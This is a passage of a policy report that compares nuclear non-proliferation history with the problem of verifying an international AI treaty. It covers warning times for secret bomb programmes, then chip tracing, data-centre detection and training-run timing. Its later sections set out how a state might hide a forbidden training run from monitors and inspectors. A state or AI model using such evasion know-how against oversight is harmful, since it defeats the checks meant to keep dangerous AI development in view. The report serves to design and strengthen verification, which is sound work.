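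The effect of a norm is hard to measure, because a government that thinks having the bomb would be shameful behaves just like one that has no use for it. The Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone did not prevent the secret work in Argentina and Brazil. On the other hand, the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea from 2006 did not cause a rush to copy them, which suggests that more than fear of being first had held other countries back.

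The simplest explanation for the low number of nuclear states is that most governments never wanted the bomb. Bleek's count supports this, since about five in six countries are not known to have even explored it. Most had no enemy that a bomb would deter, and a programme would have cost a great deal and frightened their neighbours.

But demand also depends on what other governments do. A country may decide against a bomb because an ally protects it, because inspectors have reassured it about a neighbour or because it expects sanctions. Low demand therefore doesn't show that the treaty was unnecessary. Demand for advanced AI may not be as low. Robichaud points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has many civilian uses and promises enormous benefits.

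### Preventing and delaying

Nye argues that slowing proliferation can be valuable even if nobody can stop it, because a gradual spread is more predictable and gives governments time to adjust. He does not estimate how long Carter's policies delayed proliferation, and the main statistical studies examine whether countries pursued or acquired the bomb, not how long a particular measure delayed them.

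Delaying nuclear programmes can come close to preventing them, because a measure that only lowers the yearly risk of starting one could keep many countries from ever doing so. If Fuhrmann and Lupu's percentages were each country's constant yearly chance of starting a programme, a country outside the treaty would take about 15 years on average to start one, and a member about 88 years. Real risks change from year to year, so these figures are an illustration rather than a forecast.

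For individual measures, the best evidence comes from the dates in particular cases:

| Measure | What it seems to have bought |
|---|---|
| American demands on Taiwan in 1977 | About eight years before the military ordered a new push for a weapons capability, though some secret research resumed sooner |
| The 1994 agreement with North Korea | An eight-year freeze on plutonium work, with a test four years after the freeze ended |
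| Cancelling the French reprocessing plant for Pakistan | The loss of the main plutonium route; the delay to the bomb is unknown |
| Cutting off nuclear fuel to South Africa | No clear delay, since its own enrichment plant kept running |

These figures are rough because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. North Korea, for example, might have had technical problems even without the freeze.

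A delay can become permanent if a government with different aims takes over before the bomb is ready. In Argentina, the elected president Raúl Alfonsín cut the atomic energy commission's budget by 40 per cent in 1984 and improved relations with Brazil. In November 1990 the two countries jointly renounced their nuclear weapons work. Romania's programme ended after the fall of its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in 1989. North Korea had no such change of government and still wanted the bomb when the freeze on its plutonium production ended.

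### The regime in 2026

No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006, and no other country has left the NPT. But the wider system of nuclear agreements is in poor condition.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. President Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a new agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*. American officials accuse China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers will work with three.

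New START limited existing arsenals and did nothing directly to stop the bomb from spreading. Its end still matters because the nuclear powers promised in the NPT to work towards disarmament. With no limits in force and China expanding its arsenal, the other members can reasonably complain that the promise means little.

The NPT's review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement on a final document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The conference also failed to address the use of AI in nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The failure does not change any member's legal obligations, but it suggests that members would struggle to agree on stronger rules like those adopted after the discoveries in Iraq.

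Cooperation between the great powers has suffered too. Russia once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but Nye thinks it stopped cooperating on non-proliferation when it came to depend on North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the importance of collusion, losing that cooperation is more dangerous than a failed conference.

France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and use it to strengthen the security of other European countries. The plan adds to the world's nuclear weapons, but it could also make those countries less likely to want nuclear weapons of their own if they lose confidence in American protection. Saudi Arabia has no comparable guarantee from France, and it has threatened to develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

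## How much warning did outsiders get of secret programmes?

Sanctions, inspections and threats can stop a programme only if outsiders detect it before the bomb is ready. Warning time is the date of the first usable weapon minus the date outsiders detected the programme. If they detected a programme in 1990 and it produced its first usable weapon in 1998, they had eight years' warning.

Warning helps only if it gives governments enough time to confirm what they have seen, agree on a response and wait for it to take effect. They can do this quickly when they have leverage. In September 1976 the United States demanded an end to reprocessing on Taiwan, and by April 1977, about seven months later, Taiwan had agreed to shut its reactor. Other governments had 14 years of warning about North Korea, which was not enough because nothing they tried lasted.

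The figures below are approximate. Detection means the first solid sign of possible weapons work, which usually fell well short of proof.

| Country | Work began | Outsiders detected it | First usable weapon, or halt | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1955 | 1960 | Weapon in 1967 | 6.5 years |
| India | 1964, then again in 1972 | 1974, when it tested a device | Weapon in 1988 | 14 years for a weapon, none for the test |
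| South Africa | 1971 | 1977 | Weapon in 1979 | 2 years and 3 months |
| Pakistan | 1972 | By 1979 | Weapon in 1987 | At least 8 years |
| North Korea | 1980s | 1992 | Test in 2006 | 14 years, or much less if it built a bomb in the 1990s |
| Taiwan | Mid-1960s | 1966 | Halts in 1977 and 1988 | Nearly 11 years before the first halt |
| Iraq | After 1981 | 1991, after the Gulf War | Halt in 1991 | None before the halt |
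| Libya | By 2002 | By October 2003 | Halt in December 2003 | At least 2 months before the halt |
| Syria | Uncertain | By 2007 | Halt in 2007 | Uncertain, but the reactor was not yet running |
| Iran | 1980s | 2002 | No confirmed weapon by October 2026 | 24 years so far |

Outsiders had at least two years' warning before each of the five countries in the table that built the bomb had a usable weapon, unless North Korea built one in the 1990s. They had the least warning of Iraq's programme, because they discovered its main enrichment work only after a war had interrupted it.

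### The clock in Israel and South Africa

American intelligence agencies concluded in December 1960 that Israel's Dimona reactor was at least partly for weapons, about 78 months before Israel assembled its first devices around the start of June 1967. President Kennedy did not demand regular inspections until April 1963, 28 months after the agencies reached their conclusion. The first of the new visits took another nine months to arrange, which left 41 months until Israel assembled the devices.

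This was plenty of time for diplomacy, but the warning was about the reactor. Analysts had lost sight of the 1960 finding that the project included reprocessing, and the next clear warning of reprocessing came only in February 1967, about four months before the first devices.

A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's Kalahari test site in early August 1977, about 27 months before the country's first device received its uranium in November 1979. That was enough warning to prevent a test, since France threatened South Africa within three weeks of the discovery. But preventing the bomb would have meant closing or inspecting the enrichment plant, and other governments had no quick way to make South Africa agree to that.

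The South African figure also depends on what counts as a usable weapon, because Kelley found a safety defect in the weapons of 1982 to 1988. A government that gave up on prevention in 1979, thinking the bomb was ready, would have given up too soon.

### Not seeing, misjudging and tolerating

Some outsiders missed a programme entirely, some misjudged its progress, and some saw it clearly enough but let it continue.

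Iraq before 1991 is the clearest case of outsiders failing to detect a secret programme. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports that American intelligence also missed the early construction of Syria's reactor and South Africa's preparation of its test site. Both were serious lapses, though another country's intelligence service found each site in time to act.

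The Soviet test of 1949 surprised the United States because its agencies had misjudged Soviet progress and thought a first test most likely in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The historian Vince Houghton argues that American spying on the German bomb project had succeeded because it was much more centralised than the later spying on the Soviet one, Jackson reports in *Book Review Roundtable*.

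British analysts made a subtler mistake about India. They understood what it could do but failed to predict when. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years. As *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* recounts, the committee promised at least six months' warning of a full test, but added that India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice and conceal the preparations. In December 1973 it correctly wrote that India might develop nuclear explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes. India exploded one five months later, without the warning the committee had promised.

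Sokolski thinks the third failure matters most. His report draws on a two-year project in which historians wrote accounts of eight cases and former officials criticised them. It concludes that governments' failure to act against proliferation was "rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence." At least half the time, officials who had good intelligence ignored it or played it down because they cared more about something else. For example, American agencies understood Pakistan's nuclear progress well, but the US government wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

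Sokolski's choice of cases favours this conclusion. His eight include Israel, Pakistan, Taiwan and South Korea, whose programmes the United States knew about, and leave out Iraq and Syria, where secrecy worked better. Two of the eight concern rockets rather than bombs. He also treats some disputed claims about Israel as more settled than they are, including the claim that it tested a nuclear device.

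Even so, the table supports Sokolski. The most common failure was that outsiders let a known programme continue, which happened with all five countries that built the bomb, though "tolerating" is too harsh a word for some of these cases. The United States chose to accept the Israeli and Pakistani programmes for the sake of other goals. It wanted to stop North Korea's programme but had no good way to do it. He acknowledges that officials often believed they had no strong means of pressure left once a programme was fully under way.

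He therefore recommends acting early, on incomplete evidence, while modest measures might still work. South Korea is his best example. American officials had been embarrassed when Congress discovered that India's 1974 device had used American heavy water, so they reacted almost immediately to signs of a South Korean programme. Their response to Taiwan was slower than he says, since American diplomats had heard about that project a decade before Washington forced it to stop.

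### Did analysts exaggerate or underestimate?

Early action is riskier if the intelligence is often wrong. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery had found by 2010 that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of these cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study on the same subject, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

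An earlier conference paper with nearly the same title, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the method. It reconstructed the intelligence work on 16 of the 25 countries thought to have attempted a bomb, then tested whether policy, culture, organisations or institutions explained the errors. It found that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis.

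Montgomery's main example of this distortion looks weaker in hindsight, because North Korea did go on to enrich uranium. He had noticed that American warnings about North Korean enrichment grew more ominous as relations worsened after 2000, and he doubted that a developed programme existed, but analysts under political pressure can still be right.

Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite result. He compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and wrote in Good Authority, a politics website, that the American and British ones were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct, and accuracy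 improved sharply in the 1960s. Practice may partly explain the improvement, since American agencies began assessing proliferation systematically only in the late 1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2005).

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Montgomery counted countries thought to have tried for a bomb, while the other two studies counted assessments. If analysts wrote nine good reports on a country and one badly exaggerated one, a count of countries might record a failure, while a count of reports would show 90 per cent success. Montgomery's sample also leaves out countries that analysts correctly judged to have no programme.

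A high score for accuracy can be misleading. About five in six countries are not known to have explored a nuclear weapons programme, so an agency that answered "no" for every country would be right about 84 per cent of the time without ever giving a warning. Real analysts concentrate on suspicious countries, which is harder, but a government still can't tell from a score of 80 or 90 per cent how likely it is to hear about the next bomb in time.

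Bollfrass found that estimates were better where the IAEA had stricter inspections, even if inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. The agreements a government refused to sign also gave analysts clues about which options it wanted to keep. Surprisingly, analysts did worse on programmes that relied heavily on imports. British and American intelligence agencies watched Abdul Qadeer Khan do much of his early buying, but both still underestimated Pakistan's programme.

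Bollfrass also found that analysts were more likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy. Miller argues that civilian nuclear programmes make a parallel weapons programme more likely to be discovered. Both can be right, because a large civilian industry attracts attention but also gives analysts more activity to interpret.

### The false alarm of 2002

The most damaging overestimate was of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had destroyed it in the 1990s, but in October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it. They set out this joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no revived programme.

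The analysts erred for several reasons. The journalist Gareth Porter blames a policy climate in which nearly everyone assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* adds that Iraq had deliberately kept its capabilities unclear to deter Iran, and that American intelligence failed to grasp how well the inspections had worked. The surprise of 1991 probably contributed too, because analysts who had missed a huge programme in Iraq had good reason to fear missing another.

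The government's plans also influenced the estimate, so it is hard to say how far the estimate caused the war. But it helped to justify the invasion, and President Bush later called the faulty intelligence his biggest regret, according to Koch. Bollfrass regards Iraq as a major exception to a record of underestimates. A single overestimate can still matter more than many accurate reports if it leads to a war.

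### Why uncertainty leads to both mistakes

Underestimating Israel helped it to finish a bomb, while overestimating Iraq helped to start a war over a programme that no longer existed. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), and Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), treat such cases as a bargaining problem. The basic reasoning is simple:

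1. A country that gets the bomb can demand more from its rival, and it cannot convincingly promise in advance that it won't.
2. The rival could attack to prevent this. But war is costly and many programmes fail on their own, so it prefers to wait while the bomb seems far off.
3. It attacks only when it thinks success is near and waiting has become more dangerous than fighting.
4. If everyone could see the programme's progress, the country would expect an attack before it finished and would have little reason to start.
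5. Secrecy gives the country a chance to finish first, but it also forces the rival to act on a guess.

Suppose a government thinks a neighbour's bomb would do it 100 units of harm, while an attack would do it 30 but would certainly stop the bomb. At its last chance to act, the government should attack if it thinks the neighbour has more than a 30 per cent chance of finishing the bomb. If analysts put that chance at 50 per cent when it is really 5, the government will probably start a needless war. It will wait, and probably soon face a nuclear-armed neighbour, if they say 10 per cent when the true chance is 80.

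Better information reduces both mistakes, which is an argument for inspections even if they don't catch every cheat. It can also protect a country that has really stopped, if that country wants others to know. Iraq did not entirely want others to know, because it was also trying to frighten Iran.

The last chance to act may come long before the bomb is ready. Israel destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they began operating, probably in part because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. This reasoning applies better to enemies than to friends. The United States was never going to bomb Dimona, and President Nixon's decision to tolerate an Israeli bomb had more to do with politics than with doubt about how close Israel was to having one.

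### How governments use secrecy

Countries that want the bomb choose their methods with these dangers in mind. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, summarise three strategies identified by the political scientist Vipin Narang:

- **Hedging** means building the technical ability under a legal civilian programme and putting off the decision to make a weapon. The facilities can be open to inspectors, so the main secret is what the government intends. Iran's declared enrichment after 2018 looked much like this.
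- **Hiding** means using secret sites, covert purchases and deception to finish a bomb before anybody can intervene. Iraq and Syria tried it.
- **Sprinting** means building the bomb as fast as possible and worrying less about detection. North Korea did this after it expelled inspectors in 2002.

Narang's fourth strategy is sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful friend knows about the programme but tolerates it or shields it from others. The United States tolerated the Israeli and Pakistani programmes. Both countries still kept secrets, but secrecy mattered less once the country best able to stop them had decided not to.

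Governments can change strategy. A government that has been hedging may start hiding if it thinks detection has become less likely. If a government that has been hiding fears exposure, it may sprint, so detecting a programme can shorten the time left to stop it.

Six countries in the table relied mainly on hiding their weapons work: South Africa, Taiwan, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. Only South Africa built a bomb, and even its programme did not stay hidden, since other governments found its test site two years before its first device was ready. But six cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and Iraq might have succeeded if it had not invaded Kuwait.

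### Does new technology favour hiding or finding?

Secret programmes may become easier to hide. Allison and Herzog worry that AI could replace some of the scarce experts a weapons programme needs, and that 3D printing could let a country make centrifuge parts without ordering them abroad. Detection is also improving. Commercial satellites photograph much of the world daily, heat sensors can reveal a running reactor, and software can search trade records for suspicious patterns. But Allison and Herzog argue that governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme, whereas commercial demand constantly improves the technologies that help cheats.

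They model this race mathematically. They start the technologies that help a country hide at a score of 20 and those that help others find it at 50, because they think finders currently have the advantage. The hiding score then grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while the detection score rises in steps. The further hiding pulls ahead of detection, the less likely outsiders are to detect an attempt. They assume an average of one attempt every 20 years, rising to as many as four in the same period if hiding gains a large advantage.

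These are the model's chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. Some of the percentages come from converting its expected numbers of attempts with its own formula:

| Initial doubling time of hiding technologies | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Under the slowest growth, hiding overtakes detection after a little more than six years unless governments invest heavily in detection. Under the fastest growth, the risk stays high even with large upgrades to detection. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to control the technologies themselves or reduce countries' desire for the bomb.

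As Allison and Herzog say, the numbers are illustrations, and they depend heavily on starting scores that nobody can measure. One of their tests of the model looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their published formula implies a fall of only about 6 per cent.

A more basic limitation is that the model covers only whether outsiders detect an attempt, not how early they detect it or whether they can stop it. AI might shorten warning time without making programmes harder to find, by helping engineers finish sooner. Programmes would still need fissile material. For now, those looking for secret programmes probably have the advantage, but the model is too speculative to show how long they will keep it.

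### Programmes that nobody found

Because every dataset leaves out programmes that stayed secret, detection looks more reliable than it was and the typical warning looks longer.

Allison and Herzog's model has the same problem. They partly base their rate of one attempt every 20 years on programmes discovered since 1991. If outsiders found only half of the attempts in that period, the true rate would be twice as high.

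The record is probably less complete for small or early efforts than for finished bombs. Romania's secret plutonium work became known only after its dictator fell, and South Korea's laboratory experiments became public when its government admitted to them in 2004. Without those events, both might still be unknown. An arsenal is harder to hide because it needs far more material and many more people.

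## Could a secret AI programme be found in time?

A government training a forbidden AI model in secret would need chips, electricity and skilled staff. It would need far fewer people than a nuclear weapons programme and might finish much sooner, so outsiders would have fewer traces to find and less time to act on them.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Most of the comparison below comes from two studies of how to check compliance with an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways for distrustful governments to check each other's AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a computing site can be before those methods stop working.

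| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | 31 countries had enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some time before 2013 | Fewer than 20 plants, with one company making almost all the processors |
| Tracing stocks | Inspectors keep accounts of declared material | Researchers have traced about 78 per cent of chips to an owner |
| Signs at a site | Radioactivity, uranium particles, a reactor's heat | Cooling equipment and heavy, steady use of electricity |
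| Civilian uses | Many for low-enriched fuel, few for weapon-grade material | The same chips serve ordinary businesses |
| Copying the result | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone holding a model's weights can copy them |

The supply of chips is easier to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network could order centrifuge parts from ordinary metalworking firms, but nobody can buy ASML's machines that way. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for frontier chips is impossible today and will probably remain so for some years. Control of supply may not last, though. In the 1940s, buying up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore did not keep the Soviet Union from finding enough elsewhere.

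Chips already in use are a harder problem. Weapon-grade uranium at an undeclared site is suspicious in itself, but a hall full of AI chips may only be running a chatbot for customers. Inspectors can also swab uranium particles from a wall long after the work has stopped, while chips leave no comparable trace.

Discovering a secret AI programme late is less useful than discovering a secret nuclear programme late, because model weights can be copied. Closing an enrichment plant that has already supplied one bomb still prevents the next, but by the time inspectors find a data centre where training has finished, the weights may already be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a few closely monitored data centres, but warn that security able to resist the most capable states could take many years to build.

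The US National Academies' scientific assessment *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists three main ways for a state to get material for an undeclared weapon: keeping back existing stocks, producing more in secret or diverting material from declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the AI problem in nearly the same way. They think monitoring could deal with newly made chips and with chips in declared data centres. They expect it to fail first at finding existing chips that a state has kept back, as dangerous training comes to need less compute.

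### Counting the chips

The research group Epoch AI has tried to work out who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

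The count resembles the material balance that inspectors drew up in South Africa, where a small error in measuring a large amount of waste could have hidden enough material for a bomb. A million chips is 5 per cent of the total but would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. The count therefore roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but it doesn't rule out some very large ones.

Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or what it is being used for. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings. If a government meant to cheat with the help of a company on its territory, inspectors could start with the company's name in a register, but they could not learn from it what the chips were for.

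In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that even classified government projects will have bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. This is plausible where the sellers are commercial companies that keep records and their governments will hand those records over. Tracing purchases would help less with a country that makes its own chips.

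Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres. A training run can be split across several data centres, as Google has done with Gemini models. Most data centres also have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Inspecting them all would mean entering many sensitive sites unnecessarily.

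### Recognising a data centre

A site's visibility depends largely on its size, which researchers measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. The chips use roughly 70 megawatts of this, and other equipment uses the rest. Newer hardware will need less power for the same computing capacity, because the work that chips do per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After two more years at that rate, the same capacity would need about 50 megawatts.

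Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, so analysts search satellite images for cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

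Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

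Their estimate is less comforting for a site that a government is deliberately hiding. They say hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be "difficult", but they cannot rule it out, and they are even less confident about ruling out a hidden cluster of 10,000. This is an informed judgement rather than a measured detection rate, and they say the subject needs much more research.

Electricity records are of limited help because many sites draw heavy, constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar power demands. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips. A treaty that required members to declare their large data centres would make the search easier, because inspectors could concentrate on undeclared sites.

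Public catalogues have large gaps even though most owners are not hiding their facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its searches may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such lists. Treaty inspectors should do better than these researchers, who could not demand records or enter buildings. But the researchers relied partly on permits and company documents, which a secret state project would not publish.

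How much a missed cluster matters depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. The leading data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would then have about 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity. That is reassuring if the main fear is that a cheat will overtake everyone else, but much less so if any model above a fixed level of ability would be dangerous, or if the treaty has shut down the larger sites.

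### Instruments and insiders

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each meant to be capable of revealing a violation without the others:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Separate devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner has declared.
3. Sensors measure a chip's power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all its activity.
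4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies use spies, intercepted communications and other secret sources.

The instruments in the first three layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until engineers solve several problems, such as how to trust a chip made by a rival's supplier. Accurate monitoring might also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. The other three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

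Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could plan around them. They also point out that a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. Even perfect sensors in every declared data centre would therefore achieve little if nobody could find an undeclared one.

This makes insiders especially valuable, as Chang Hsien-yi was in Taiwan. The published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors from OpenAI, those for Meta's Llama 3 name 529 and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254. The Manhattan Project's workforce was far larger. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would be about 25 per cent. The lower estimate of each person's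 chance may be more realistic for a secret state project, because the government would pick loyal people and watch them. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to report a violation.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research as well as on training. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern known organisations, five concern the use of monitored chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. In one of these, world leaders would publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders.

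Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In a dictatorship, asylum for a whistleblower's family might matter more than money. He also recommends short-notice inspections that a state has no right to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections, but no member has ever requested one, so having the right to inspect does not guarantee that governments will be willing to use it.

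Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to test them. Inspectors are more likely to notice these larger tests than the original experiments.

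### How long would a secret training run take?

The length of a training run depends on three numbers:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a forbidden model needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is 500 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. With 100,000 chips, the calculation is:

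5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days

A cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to hide, but on these figures it takes about four years to finish a run that the larger, hard-to-hide cluster finishes in a tenth of the time.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cheat who started two years into the ban would need only a ninth as many operations, and 10,000 chips could do the work in about 160 days. The work would be finished about two years and five months after the ban began, well before a cheat who had started on the first day with the old methods would finish.

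Estimates of this improvement vary widely. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 put the time for compute needs to halve at about eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The table shows how much this matters for a run on 10,000 chips that starts two years into a ban:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 years |
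| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | About 440 days |
| 3 times | About 160 days |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | About 50 days |

A ban might slow improvement in algorithms, especially if it covered research. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would improve by about 12 per cent a year, and the run in the table would still take more than three years. Progress might not slow that much, because a few well-equipped researchers could produce more than their share of it and AI systems could do some of the work. Some improvements also help more at one scale of training than another, so an average rate may not apply to a particular secret project.

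The example also assumes that the chips run without interruption and communicate well enough to work as one cluster, and that the first attempt succeeds. A real project would probably lose time to breakdowns and failed experiments. With more chips, it would need less time. A comment in *Additional research for Plan A*, a LessWrong discussion of a proposed slowdown, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's compute, before allowing for detection. A project that size would finish the example run in about ten days. The comment is weak evidence about how much a state could hide, but it shows how much the result depends on the number of missing chips.

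The time inspectors have to find a secret programme also depends on the legal limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with limits on training, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the example run would be legal under two of them. A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the strictest limit in about three days. A developer that had just passed such a low limit would still be far from a very powerful model, but inspectors would have almost no chance of interrupting that first violation.

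### What would have to be ready?

The run in the example lasts 145 days, so outsiders would have less warning than that unless they noticed the preparations. If they discovered the cluster halfway through the run, they would have about ten weeks. In the known nuclear cases outsiders usually had years, and even Taiwan took about seven months to give in.

A large purchase of chips or a half-built data centre could provide earlier warning, but a state that misused an existing data centre would not need to buy or build anything. If inspectors came every three months, as they do at some nuclear sites, a state with 100,000 chips could begin the example run just after one visit. By the next visit, only about 55 days would remain to stop it. Declared data centres that large would therefore need continuous monitoring.

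Much of the equipment for monitoring AI chips would take longer to develop than a training run would last. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips and their locations in less than a year. They estimate two to four years for a system that locates chips by timing their replies to signals, and two to five for tamper-resistant devices that check what a chip is doing. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume strong political support. A government that funds this work only after a suspicious discovery will not have the equipment in time.

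The first count of chips is the most urgent task. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if new chips could reach only monitored sites, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips just once, when the treaty began. Hidden chips would also age, unlike hidden uranium. But better algorithms could make old chips more useful, so an error in the first count might become more dangerous with time.

Members would also need to agree in advance on how to respond to evidence that falls short of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand closer monitoring, require a temporary pause of the cluster and finally impose partial penalties. The temporary pause looks the most useful when time is short. Switching off chips for a few weeks costs money but is reversible, so governments could demand it on much weaker evidence than they would need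 for sanctions or an air strike.

A pause works only if someone has the authority to order it and the owner complies. The IAEA's board took more than three years to report Iran's secret nuclear work to the Security Council. If an AI treaty sent each suspicion through a similar process, the response would usually come too late. The treaty would need a small body able to order a pause within days, and members would have to agree beforehand on the penalties for refusing. They would also need a rule for when a government is responsible for a company's violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations promptly, so that failing to report one would count against them.

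### Seeing enough without seeing too much

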